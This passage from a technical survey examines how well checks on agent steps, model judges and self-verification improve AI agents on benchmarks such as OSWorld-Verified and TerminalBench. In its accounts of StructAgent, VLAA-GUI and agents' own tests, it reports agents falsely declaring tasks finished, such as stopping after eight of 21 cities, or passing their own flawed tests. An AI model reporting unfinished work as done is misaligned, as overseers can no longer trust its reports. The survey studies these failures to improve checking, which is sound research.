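| ReAct, for comparison | 36.0% | 25.6% |

Without either check, the system barely outperformed ReAct. Similarly, in AutoDW, a more elaborate way of choosing actions helped little until the harness could reject a result and replace it. The check after each call helped more than the check before it, even though it rejected fewer calls. This is probably because a malformed call often fails with an error message the agent can act on, whereas an empty result marked as a success gives no warning.

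There are two reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. The paper's conclusion describes a different project, a method for evaluating when models should refuse to use tools. Some ablation scores also don't match a whole number of tasks. For example, the version without the second check scored 79.6% on financial analysis with GPT-5.2, which is 31.84 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. Averaging over repeated runs could explain this, but the full system's scores on those tasks all correspond to whole numbers.

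The postcondition also tests only what the tool returns. In the address task, "Record saved" would pass even with the wrong postcode, unless the database also returned the saved fields. AutoDW would be better able to catch this error because it reads the software's state after each action.

### Other checks on individual steps

*ToolGate* applies preconditions to every call, while *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) focuses on the riskiest calls, adding four fixed rules that catch attempts to change data in violation of a policy. On 50 tasks with a cheap model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most studies of checking provide weaker confirmation than this.

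Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which at least one rule was triggered, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. With the stronger GPT-5.2 model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. That test had only five runs per task and was not repeated, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

An agent can also use a check to choose between actions before running any of them. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the agent proposes several actions at each step and a language model picks one. On the tool-use benchmark TauBench, success rose from 48.7% with one proposal per step to 55.7% with nine. On Terminal-Bench, it rose from 49.8% to 54.3%. These gains are smaller than AutoDW's, but the rejected actions never run and so don't need to be undone, which makes the method also suitable for actions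 such as sending an email.

A step check may help a weak model in a more basic way, by stopping it from taking unproductive steps until it runs out. In the pilot by Afoud and Wu, the agents without checks answered none of their questions, and every run ended at a limit on steps or text. The agent with checks and no planner answered four of the five questions and declined to answer the fifth. Simple code made eight of the nine observed corrections, with no extra model calls. But the checked versions also had new rules for handling repeated actions and malformed output, so the pilot doesn't show how much of the difference came from checking.

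A check can also help without raising the success rate. In the main experiment by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues, with 300 runs over two tasks and three levels of simulated faults, checking the database before a retry greatly reduced duplicate actions but left task success about the same. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome email. Their formal definition of success for that task covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of emails, so an agent that sent the email twice could still pass.

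## Step checks in agents that operate software through the screen

AutoDW could list exactly what each edit changed because it edited the Word document through functions and could read the contents back. An agent that works through the screen usually has only the next screenshot to show what its action changed.

### Why a screenshot is weak evidence

Suppose the agent correcting Rosa Lindqvist's address has to use the database's ordinary window. It types the postcode and clicks "Save". The click may miss the button, because the model estimates the button's position from an image. If the harness shrinks the screenshot first, the model also has to convert positions back to the full-size screen, and an error there shifts all its clicks without warning. A dialog box may block the click, or the typing may go to a different window that is active. The next screenshot may be taken before the program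 has redrawn its window. Even a screenshot that shows the new postcode doesn't prove it was saved, because the screen displays what the program holds in memory, which may differ from the saved file.

*Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these problems. Clicking remains a weak point even for current models. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) uses more than 67,000 human annotations to study where agents go wrong, and lists misplaced clicks and actions that don't serve the current subgoal among the main failures.

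Researchers often test these agents on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks on a real Linux machine. Most use a version with 361 tasks, which leaves out eight that need Google Drive. The tasks involve programs such as a web browser, office software, an image editor and an email client, and 93 need more than one program. A script checks the state the agent leaves behind, so an agent that edits a file without saving it fails. Agents are usually limited to 100 actions per task. When the original OSWorld came out in 2024, the best model completed 12.2% of its tasks and people completed 72.4%.

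### Looking behind the screen

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *StructAgent*, built a harness that keeps a record of what the task requires and lets only a separate verifier mark a requirement as met. It works as follows:

1. A model reads the instruction and the first screen and writes a short list of requirements, all marked as pending.
2. A planner chooses the next subgoal and an actor carries it out. After each round of actions, a model compares the screens before and after, and decides whether the actor should carry on or hand back to the planner.
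3. When the actor hands back, the verifier judges whether the requirement has been met. It can run one read-only probe, such as searching a saved file for some text or reading the cells of a spreadsheet.
4. The probe returns true, false or unknown. A definite answer overrides what the screenshot suggested, and an unknown sends the verifier back to the screenshot.
5. When the planner says the task is done, every requirement must have passed, and another model that has not seen the plan looks for faults.

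Comparing screens in step 2 is close to per-step checking. The stronger check runs only at the end of a subgoal, and it still relies on the screenshot when no probe gives a usable result.

In one task, the agent had to extract an image from an attached document and set it as the wallpaper. It appeared to export the image, but the verifier found no such file and kept the requirement pending. The agent tried again and set the wallpaper only after a command confirmed that the file existed. In another task, the agent had to fill in 21 host cities in a table of conferences and declared the job finished after eight. The final auditor rejected the claim, and the agent filled in the other 13.

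StructAgent raised the success rate of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, from 31.6% to 62.2%. Checks probably account for only part of that gain. The baseline may be too low, since Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists the same model at 56.2%. The set-ups may differ, but against that baseline the gain would be 6 points instead of 31. Wu and colleagues also ran the model in three other harnesses. One, Agent S3, has no verified record of requirements but reached 60.2%, completing about seven fewer tasks than StructAgent in one run of each.

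Better tools probably explain much of the rest. StructAgent's actor can edit spreadsheets, documents and slides through functions instead of the mouse, and StructAgent's success rate on spreadsheet tasks rose from 15.2% to 76.6%. The rate rose from 45.5% to 68.2% on VS Code tasks and from 50.0% to 66.7% on operating system tasks. But according to Wu and colleagues, the verifier could use hard evidence most often in VS Code and the operating system, and relied more on how the screen looked in the office programs. If hard evidence were the main cause of the gains, they should be larger in VS Code than in spreadsheets. StructAgent also has a memory bank of plans and tips from earlier runs on other tasks. Wu and colleagues did not report OSWorld-Verified runs that left out the verifier, the tools or the memory, so the paper doesn't show how much each contributed.

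Wu and colleagues tested the verifier on its own, using 354 finished runs whose true results they knew. It accepted 81% of the successful runs, compared with 67% for a verifier that saw only screenshots. The published figures imply that about the same share of approved runs, a little over a quarter, had actually failed with either verifier. The probes therefore mostly reduced mistaken rejections of successful runs. In a separate review of 83 failed runs, Wu and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the actor in 33%, the planner in 30% and the verifier in 30%.

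### Judging from the picture

*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes VLAA-GUI, a harness that checks for completion mainly by looking at the screen. The prompt tells the agent to write one to three success criteria that would be visible on the screen, such as a file name appearing in a folder, and to review them at every step. This part of the checking relies only on the prompt. Once the agent considers every criterion met, a separate call to the same model acts as judge, rereading the original instruction, the latest screenshot and the recent history. The agent can't finish successfully until the judge agrees. The judge's instructions tell it to risk rejecting finished work rather than approve unfinished work.

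One task was to turn a barely visible slide number red. The agent changed the color in one master slide (a template for other slides) and said it was done. The judge rejected the result because the number was still gray and the file was unsaved. The agent then searched for instructions, learned that a presentation can have several master slides, and found the one it had missed. The judge rejected the result again because the file was unsaved, then accepted it once the agent saved the file.

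The search in that example comes from a second component of VLAA-GUI, a model with web access that returns written instructions. A third component, the loop breaker, makes the agent change its method after it repeats an action twice with no visible effect, and its whole strategy after the same screen appears three times. Han and colleagues tested VLAA-GUI without each component in turn on OSWorld-Verified and on WindowsAgentArena, a similar set of 154 Windows tasks. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, from including each component.

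| Model and benchmark | Action limit | Completion check | Loop breaker | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld-Verified | 50 | +2.6 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld-Verified | 100 | +2.9 | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld-Verified | 15 | −11.3 | −6.2 | −9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld-Verified | 50 | −2.9 | +4.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, OSWorld-Verified | 100 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +3.0 |
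| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 50 | +9.1 | +7.8 | +11.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, WindowsAgentArena | 100 | +9.7 | +5.2 | +7.1 |

A gap of 2.9 points on OSWorld-Verified is about ten tasks, which could easily be chance. The 11-point loss with a limit of 15 actions is too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Flash probably ran out of actions, because the check uses some up and the model needs more actions than Sonnet to complete a task. The check helped most on Windows, where success on office tasks rose from 13.9% to 35.0% with a limit of 100 actions.

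Even with the check, most failed runs ended with the agent wrongly declaring success. On OSWorld-Verified, with a limit of 100 actions, the check reduced these false claims from 105 to 91 for Sonnet 4.6 and from 102 to 100 for Gemini 3 Flash. Model judges tend to approve failed runs, and this one can also miss errors because the screen may look right when a file's contents are wrong.

In a smaller experiment on 60 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the basic agent scored 65.1%. Adding only the completion check raised the score to 67.2%, a gain of about one task, while the average number of actions per task rose from 17 to 27 and the number of model calls from 28 to at least 89. Adding the loop breaker and search as well raised the score to 77.2%, with 20 actions and 47 calls. A rejection may therefore be more useful when the agent also gets help finding something else to try, much as AutoDW's agent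 gained most when it could switch to a different function. This explanation is plausible, but 60 tasks are too few to establish it firmly.

On OSWorld-Verified, Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.2% with VLAA-GUI's basic tools and 71.7% with all three components, a small gain. The same model scored 72.1% with Anthropic's own tools.

### What a strong model loses without the checks

Yu and colleagues work at Huawei, and their agent runs on the company's openJiuwen software with Claude Opus 5. It scored 93.5% on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent with the same model. The harness has three parts:

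- **Before acting**, a read-only pass loads notes on the relevant programs and checks that the files and programs the task names exist. It can end an impossible task, but only if it gives evidence.
- **After acting**, each reply reports whether the harness delivered the click or keystrokes, and includes a fresh picture of the window. The harness sends input aimed at a window only if it can bring that window to the front. The agent can also read a saved file back from disk.
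- **Throughout the task**, the harness keeps the last three screenshots in view, reminds the model about unsaved edits and the number of actions left, and refuses a call that has already failed six times in the same way.

The feedback after each action shows only whether the input reached the window. The model itself has to check whether the click had the right effect, and it can skip that check, so this approach is looser than per-step checking.

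Yu and colleagues removed one part at a time and ran each reduced version once, on the kinds of task where they expected that part to matter.

| Part removed | Tasks | Score with it | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before acting | 50 (operating system, image editing) | 50 | 47 |
| Tracking, with only the latest screenshot kept | 93 (several programs) | 83.2 | 77.1 |
| Tracking, with every screenshot kept | 93 (several programs) | 83.2 | 78.1 |
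| Check after acting | 49 (word processing, image editing) | 49 | 47 |

The full agent had solved all 50 tasks in the first row and all 49 in the last, so the reduced versions could only tie or do worse. Yu and colleagues also say that some tasks pass on one run and fail on the next, so a difference of one or two tasks means little.

Without the check before acting, the agent still recognized all 14 impossible tasks, but it lost three tasks. It wrongly declared one impossible and failed the other two because it hadn't read notes that the harness normally loads in advance. One of these notes explains that "the current directory" means the directory of the open terminal. The check before acting seems to help largely by supplying knowledge.

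Without the check after acting, the agent failed two tasks, but neither failure came from an unnoticed bad click. In the word-processing task, the agent had to convert uppercase text to lowercase. It misunderstood the request and changed only the passages written entirely in capitals, then read the saved file and correctly confirmed that the change was there. In the image-editing task, the benchmark's script failed to export a file, and the full agent had failed the same task in an earlier run.

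The agent became less efficient without automatic screenshots. It asked to see the screen 195 times over the 26 image-editing tasks, up from 61. Model calls rose from 331 to 513 and the estimated cost from $31 to $48. Opus 5 evidently kept checking its work, and the harness's automatic screenshots had made those checks cheaper.

The largest drop, five or six points, was on tasks that involve several programs. That experiment changed the reminders and the number of screenshots together, so it can't show which mattered. Both changes concern the agent's memory of what it has done rather than tests of its actions.

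None of these experiments explains the 10-point lead over Anthropic's agent. Yu and colleagues' agent can run shell commands and edit files directly, without these counting towards the limit of 100 actions, while Anthropic's works only through the screen. Yu and colleagues also wrote most of their agent's two dozen or so general working rules after seeing it fail. If some of those failures were on the benchmark's own tasks, the score overstates how well the agent would do on new ones.

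### Skyvern's account of its own agent

On websites, the most often-quoted evidence for adding a plan and then a check comes from a company that sells the result. Skyvern, which makes a browser agent, published an account in 2025 of how its score rose on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 real websites:

| Version | WebVoyager score |
|---|---|
| One prompt that decides and acts in a loop | about 45% |
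| Planner added | about 68.7% |
| Validator added | 85.85% |

Skyvern's example is an order for an iPhone, a case and a screen protector. The first version sometimes put three iPhones in the cart, because it chose each action from what the page showed and lost track of what it had added. The planner split the order into separate goals and kept a list of the finished ones. But sometimes the agent clicked "add to cart", the shop added nothing, and the planner treated the click as successful and moved on. The validator checks whether the agent has met each goal and reports failures so the planner can set a new one. It checks goals, which may take several clicks, rather than individual actions.

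The failures are convincing examples of what a plan and a check can each do, but the scores are much weaker evidence. In its launch note on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, Skyvern attributes the 45% partly to poor memory of past actions. The planner supplied that memory, so its 24-point gain reflects more than planning. Skyvern published the full record of the final run, but gives only approximate totals for the earlier versions and doesn't say what else changed between them. It used a mixture of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, removed eight outdated tasks and changed the dates in others.

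WebVoyager scores are also hard to compare. *Emergence WebVoyager* found that some of the benchmark's tasks are ambiguous and that testers run it in different ways. Skyvern itself later complained in *Web Bench* that WebVoyager mostly involves reading pages. Checks on actions should matter more for tasks such as filling in forms, which WebVoyager covers less well.

### What stronger models leave for checks to do

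Models have improved faster than most harnesses. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies the official results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, both without a special harness. Fable 5's score is well above the best results for StructAgent (78.9%) and VLAA-GUI (77.5%), though both used weaker models. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which has its own harness, led the leaderboard in August at 90.2%, and Yu and colleagues' agent has since passed it.

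The fairer comparison keeps the model the same:

| Model | Harness added | Without it | With it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | StructAgent | 27.0% | 46.9% | 19.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | StructAgent | 31.6% | 62.2% | 30.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | VLAA-GUI's three components | 69.2% | 71.7% | 2.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | StructAgent | 75.2% | 78.9% | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | openJiuwen | 83.4% | 93.5% | 10.1 |

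The first four rows suggest that a harness adds little to a good model, but the last row contradicts this. The ability to run code may explain the difference. Intelligence-Indeed Agent and Pointer Agent can also run code, and the Pointer Agent harness scored 81.5% with Sonnet 4.6, nine points above the model's own result. Every harness also changed something besides the checks, so these comparisons put an upper limit on what the checks contributed.

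Browser tasks and tasks with several programs account for 81% of the points the openJiuwen agent lost. In the browser it had almost no advantage over Anthropic's agent (80.3% against 80.2%), possibly because a live website has no saved file to read back.

Some of the remaining failures come from scripts that reject valid results or from broken tasks. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong for these reasons. If the same share applied to the 60 or so tasks that Opus 5 failed with Anthropic's agent, about nine would be wrongly marked. That is 2.5 points, as large as many of the effects in this section. Among the genuine failures, Qian found that errors in checking and planning outweighed errors in carrying out actions, so better checks could still prevent some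 failures.

Newer tests leave much more room for improvement. OSWorld 2.0 allows agents up to 500 steps, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times. It scored 72.6%, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* puts Claude Fable 5.1 first at 77.9%. Both scores include partial credit. Steel's leaderboard reports that Fable 5.1 completed only 41.7% of the tasks under strict scoring. It also notes that Anthropic had modified some tasks and their grading for that run. The gap means that many runs get part of a long job right but miss something else. Checks along the way should help most with such jobs, but none of the three harness papers tests its checks on OSWorld 2.0.

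## How often the checks themselves are right

Most of the experiments so far measured whether an agent with a check completed more tasks. They provide much less information about how often the check was right. To measure that, researchers need to know both the check's result and whether the work it examined was correct.

### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a check reads Rosa Lindqvist's record back after the agent saves it. There are four possible outcomes:

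| | The check raises an alarm | The check passes the record |
|---|---|---|
| The postcode is wrong | Caught error: the agent can fix it before the email goes out | Missed error: the email carries the wrong postcode |
| The postcode is right | False alarm: the agent may redo or spoil a correct record | Correct pass |

The detection rate d describes the top row, and the false-alarm rate f describes the bottom row. Neither tells the employee what she most wants to know, which is how likely a record is to be right once it has passed. That also depends on c, the share of records that were right before the check. The share of passes that are deserved is

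c(1 − f) / [c(1 − f) + (1 − c)(1 − d)].

Take a check that catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of correct work, and apply it to agents of different quality:

| Work that was right before the check | Passes that are deserved | Alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 24% |
| 70% | 84% | 72% |
| 50% | 69% | 86% |
| 30% | 49% | 93% |
| 10% | 20% | 98% |

The check is the same in every row. With a poor agent, most alarms are genuine, but a pass is weak evidence that the work is correct. As agents improve, passes become more reliable and false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms, reaching three in four with a good agent. This is why the break-even condition for false alarms gets harder to meet.

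### Ten agents at the command line

Luo, Wei and colleagues measured all four outcomes in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They ran ten models on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 command-line jobs, with three attempts at each job. The harness did not tell the agents to check their work. The measurement had three steps:

1. Three language models read the record of each run without seeing its grade. They voted on the moment when the agent first had a complete solution, and on whether its first round of checks after that exposed an error.
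2. A program replayed the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment, up to that moment.
3. The benchmark's official grader scored the solution as it then stood.

This produced 2,498 graded first solutions. The labels are somewhat noisy, since each judge agreed with hand-corrected labels 77% to 87% of the time on a sample of 20 runs. GLM-5.2, one of the judges, was also one of the ten agents.

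In one job, the agent had to use Coq, a program that verifies proofs, to complete a proof that n + m = m + n. It filled the gaps and compiled the file, but Coq returned an error because one step applied a rule in the wrong direction. The agent corrected the step and compiled again, and the proof passed.

Agents checked their first complete solution 99.53% of the time. The first round of checks caught 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents then repaired 49.36% of those. Of the solutions flagged as wrong, 92.65% were wrong, and 90.25% of correct solutions passed. Yet only 51.52% of the solutions that passed were correct, mostly because only 31.93% of first solutions were correct. Putting the averages into the formula gives 52%, almost exactly the measured figure.

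| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions caught | Passes deserved | Caught errors repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20% | 72% | 44% | 25% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 42% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25% | 63% | 45% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% | 71% | 51% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 63% | 54% | 55% | 57% |
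| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 56% | 68% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 63% | 76% | 79% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |

Qwen3.5-9B caught a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 did, but the work it passed was correct less than half as often. The stronger models probably catch a smaller share because they make fewer obvious mistakes and their remaining errors are harder to find, not because they are worse at checking.

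Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Multiplying the rates in the table gives about 18.5 points from errors that agents caught in the first round of checks and repaired. Much of the rest probably comes from errors that the first round missed and the agent fixed later. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, such errors could account for nearly half of the 36.5-point gain. The detection rate covers only the first round, so it understates how many errors agents find if they keep testing.

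Luo and colleagues emphasise that a model's repair rate correlates strongly with its final accuracy (r = 0.98 across the ten models). The accuracy of the first solution correlates with final accuracy just as strongly (also 0.98 in the same table), so repair rate may largely be another measure of how capable the model is. The correlation doesn't show that training a model to repair better would raise its score by a matching amount.

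All these checks examined complete solutions, so the rates may not apply to checks of single steps. Errors may be easier to find in a single record, but many steps produce nothing an agent can test until later steps are done.

### How wrong work gets past the agent's own tests

*FeatureArc* (2026) comes closer to checking along the way. Its coding agents add features to a program in stages, and hidden tests grade each stage. The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages were correct, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' tests passed about 77% of the correct stages and 70% of the incorrect ones, so a pass was weak evidence that a stage was correct.

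How often a pass is correct also depends on the base rate of success. When the previous stage had succeeded, 71.3% of the agents' passes were correct, compared with 24.5% when it had failed. Some of that gap may come from agents failing repeatedly on hard projects, but missed errors in code that later stages build on would also widen it.

An agent's tests often contain the same mistake they are supposed to find, as in Luu's Zstd experiment. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed attempts to write engineering simulation programs. In 71 of them (28.5%), the program and the agent's reference calculation agreed because both relied on the same error or unchecked assumption. Other agents tested too few shapes or loads. One, using GPT-5.6 Luna, changed a formula after its tests had passed, so the passing result applied only to an earlier version of the program.

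Tests can also be correct but incomplete. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent built a document service that had to tie certain tokens to the user who requested them. The program did this correctly, but none of the agent's tests checked it. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the tokens to the browsing session instead, the program still passed all the agent's tests, but an independent verifier caught the fault.

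Sometimes a check correctly reports a failure and the agent ignores it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* looked at 300 requests that coding agents had failed. In at least 43 of them (14.3%), a test that failed in grading had also been reported as failing the last time it appeared in the agent's own test output.

### Training a model to check its own work

Luo and colleagues also trained three Qwen3.5 models to get better at checking and repairing solutions. The model being trained, or student, worked on a task until it had a complete solution. GLM-5.2, a stronger model, then took over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, repair any fault and check again. The researchers kept only the runs that passed the official grader, deleted those instructions, and trained the student to imitate only GLM-5.2's part of each run.

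The comparison models are copies of the same models, trained to imitate complete runs by GLM-5.2 using the same 7,400 to 7,600 tasks per model. The table gives average success rates over three runs.

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Imitating whole runs | Imitating only the checking and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| TerminalBench2.1 | Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
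| TerminalBench2.1 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-27B | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The method raised scores on TerminalBench2.1 by 9.7 to 16.9 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which the training tasks did not cover, scores stayed within about four points of where they started, while imitating whole runs lowered them badly. This is probably because a student that copies whole runs learns to check GLM-5.2's solutions but then has to check its own, which contain different mistakes.

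Better first solutions accounted for 5.5 points of the average 12.7-point gain, although the training covered only what happens after the first solution. The other 7.2 points came from later work, but that figure doesn't separate better detection from better repair. The trained agents needed fewer turns but wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. Total token use still fell because the model reread its history less often.

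### Judges that approve failed runs

Many harnesses use a separate model to judge whether the agent succeeded, based on its screenshots and actions. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models as judges of about 1,300 finished runs. The runs came from a web agent that completed 47% of its tasks and a desktop agent that completed 22%.

Every model was biased towards approval. The judges approved between 80% and 96% of the successful runs, but detected only between 34% (Gemini 2.5 Lite) and 78% (GPT-5) of the failed ones. They often wrote reasoning that justified the wrong verdict. In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. The judge approved the run even though the agent searched, put a product in the cart without comparing prices, and never checked out.

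The usual remedies barely helped. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, step-by-step reasoning raised detection on the web runs from 44% to 47%, and a majority vote over eight verdicts reached 48%. Forcing the judge to choose between success and failure, without a "partial success" option, lowered detection to 36%.

Asking the judge to describe the task before showing it the run did help. In the first call, the model gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people normally do such a task. In the second, it judges the run using that description. In the shopping example, the judge then detected that the agent had skipped the price comparison. The last row of the table below applies the formula for deserved passes, which Andrade and colleagues also give, to Gemini 2.5 Flash's results.

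| | Web runs, plain judge | Web runs, description first | Desktop runs, plain judge | Desktop runs, description first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs detected | 47% | 71% | 63% | 81% |
| Successful runs approved | 90% | 84% | 97% | 92% |
| Approvals that are deserved | 60% | 72% | 43% | 58% |

The plain judge was better at spotting failures on the desktop runs, but its approvals there were less likely to be correct because the desktop agent failed much more often. The judge's description and verdict have to come from separate calls. When it wrote both in one answer, detection rose only from 47% to 49%, apparently because the model fitted the description to the run it was judging.

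Stronger agents were also harder to judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 63% of failures by agents built on older models, but only 47% of failures by an agent that also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 28% of the same agent's failures. When a cheap model checks an expensive one, it may therefore approve most of the expensive model's mistakes.

### Checking every five steps or only at the end

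Andrade and colleagues also tested both judges on live runs, where a judge that rejected the work so far sent written feedback to the agent. The judge reviewed the run either whenever the agent signaled that it was finished or every five steps. This is one of the few direct comparisons of checking frequency with the judge held constant. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Judge | When it checks | Desktop tasks (OSWorld) | Web tasks (VisualWebArena) |
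|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 21.7% | 45.0% |
| Plain | When the agent finishes | 23.4% | 46.1% |
| Plain | Every five steps | 24.3% | 46.9% |
| Description first | When the agent finishes | 24.9% | 54.0% |
| Description first | Every five steps | 26.5% | 54.9% |

Checking every five steps did better in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Each gap is small enough to be chance, but their consistent direction is some evidence of a real difference. On the web tasks, replacing the plain judge with the better one gained about 8 points, so the judge's accuracy mattered far more than how often it was used.

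Andrade and colleagues expected frequent checks to matter most on the desktop, where an agent can delete a file or reach a state it can't get out of. Results for individual programs fit this only partly. On tasks that use several programs, the desktop agent completed 8% with no judge, 9% with a check at the end and 13% with a check every five steps. On slide presentations, it completed more with the check at the end (35%) than with the frequent checks (29%). These breakdowns are rough because each program has few tasks. The experiment did not test checking every step.

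False alarms rarely made the agent fail on the web tasks. The better judge wrongly rejected a successful run on 7.4% of tasks, but this turned a success into a failure on only 0.8% of tasks. That is about one in nine false alarms, compared with the one in five assumed in the earlier worked example.

A more accurate judge would still help a lot. In another experiment, the web agent retried whole tasks up to three times, reflecting on the judge's verdict after each attempt. The better judge raised the success rate by up to 10.4 points, and using the benchmark's own grading scripts as a near-perfect judge raised it by up to 21 points.

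### Checks written in code

Code can check some properties of an action with no errors at all. Althoubi tested this on 9,930 commands for 482 command-line tools. Of these, 1,986 were valid. The other 7,944 had one of four faults: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, or an invalid option in its long or short form. Before a command runs, his checker makes three tests:

- The shell, the program that interprets commands, parses the command without running it.
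- The checker looks up whether the program is installed.
- It looks for each option in a list extracted from the program's help text.

Together the tests caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in under 3 milliseconds. Parsing and lookup alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms, because they directly test what makes those commands invalid. All 198 false alarms came from the third test, when the checker couldn't read the form in which the help text listed an option.

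Althoubi suggests blocking a command when it fails either of the exact tests, and only warning the agent about a suspicious option. He also stopped the checker from flagging one ambiguous type of option, in which several letters follow a single dash. This cut false alarms to 7.0%. Detection did not fall, but the test could not have shown a drop because none of his invalid commands contained a faulty option of that type.

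The test set's high share of invalid commands also makes the checker's alarms look more reliable. Four in five of the commands were invalid, and 97.5% of the alarms were genuine. If only 5% of a real agent's commands were invalid, about a third of the alarms would be genuine. Real agents may make even fewer errors, since all 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. Because that sample contained no errors, it can't show how many real errors the checker would catch.

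His experiment on code edits helps explain why some mistakes produce no error for a check to detect. As described earlier, edits that named a line number corrupted nearly every file after a one-line shift. A line number always points to some line, so the editing tool can't tell that the line is the wrong one and reports success. When an edit quotes the code it replaces, the tool can look for that code and report a failure to the agent if it isn't there. Edits that name a function can also go wrong without an error. Even in unchanged files, 12.7% of them changed the wrong function because two functions shared a name.

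How strictly the tool matches the quoted code matters as well:

- **Exact matching** never edited the wrong place, but it applied only 17.6% of edits once the file had changed.
- **Approximate matching** applied 97.7% and silently misplaced 2.3%. For edits made of several small pieces, which quote less code per piece, it misplaced 39.3%.
- **Approximate matching that refuses doubtful cases** misplaced one edit in 8,320. It applied about half of the single-piece edits to changed files and sent the rest back to the agent.

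The same applies outside programming. If an agent searches for Rosa Lindqvist and opens "the second row", it will open whatever record is there, even if a new customer has just pushed hers down a row. If it looks her up by customer number and name together, a mismatch produces an error.

These guards don't check whether the result is right, but code that does can raise false alarms too. Andrade and colleagues found that VisualWebArena's original grading scripts accepted only 58% of the runs that human annotators marked as successful. Their corrected scripts accepted 92%.

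Agents that write checking programs make the same kind of mistake. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 agent-written checkers that contained conditions the task didn't justify. Eight had passed the agents' own trials because every trial solution happened to satisfy the extra condition. One agent tested its checker for a bug in the web framework Django only on fixes to a single file. The checker accepted those fixes, so these trials didn't reveal that it would reject a valid fix made elsewhere.

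### GPT-4 checking its own answers, and what has changed

An early, influential test of self-checking found that it usually made answers worse. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 four kinds of puzzle, with 100 of each:

- combining four numbers to make 24
- colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour
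- planning how to stack blocks
- the same block puzzles with the names of actions and objects disguised

In one version, GPT-4 answered, checked its answer in a separate call and tried again if it found a mistake, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a program that was always right checked the answers and reported only whether each was correct. In a third, the researchers asked GPT-4 the original question up to 15 times, without feedback, until the program accepted an answer.

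| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 judges itself | Program judges | Repeated attempts, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Disguised blocks | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

Self-checking raised the score by 15 points on the ordinary block puzzles but lowered it on the other three puzzles, with a large drop only for graph colouring. The difference comes mostly from how often GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its judgments, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often citing connections that weren't in the graph. It then replaced right answers with wrong ones. On the ordinary block puzzles, it rejected only 15% of correct plans.

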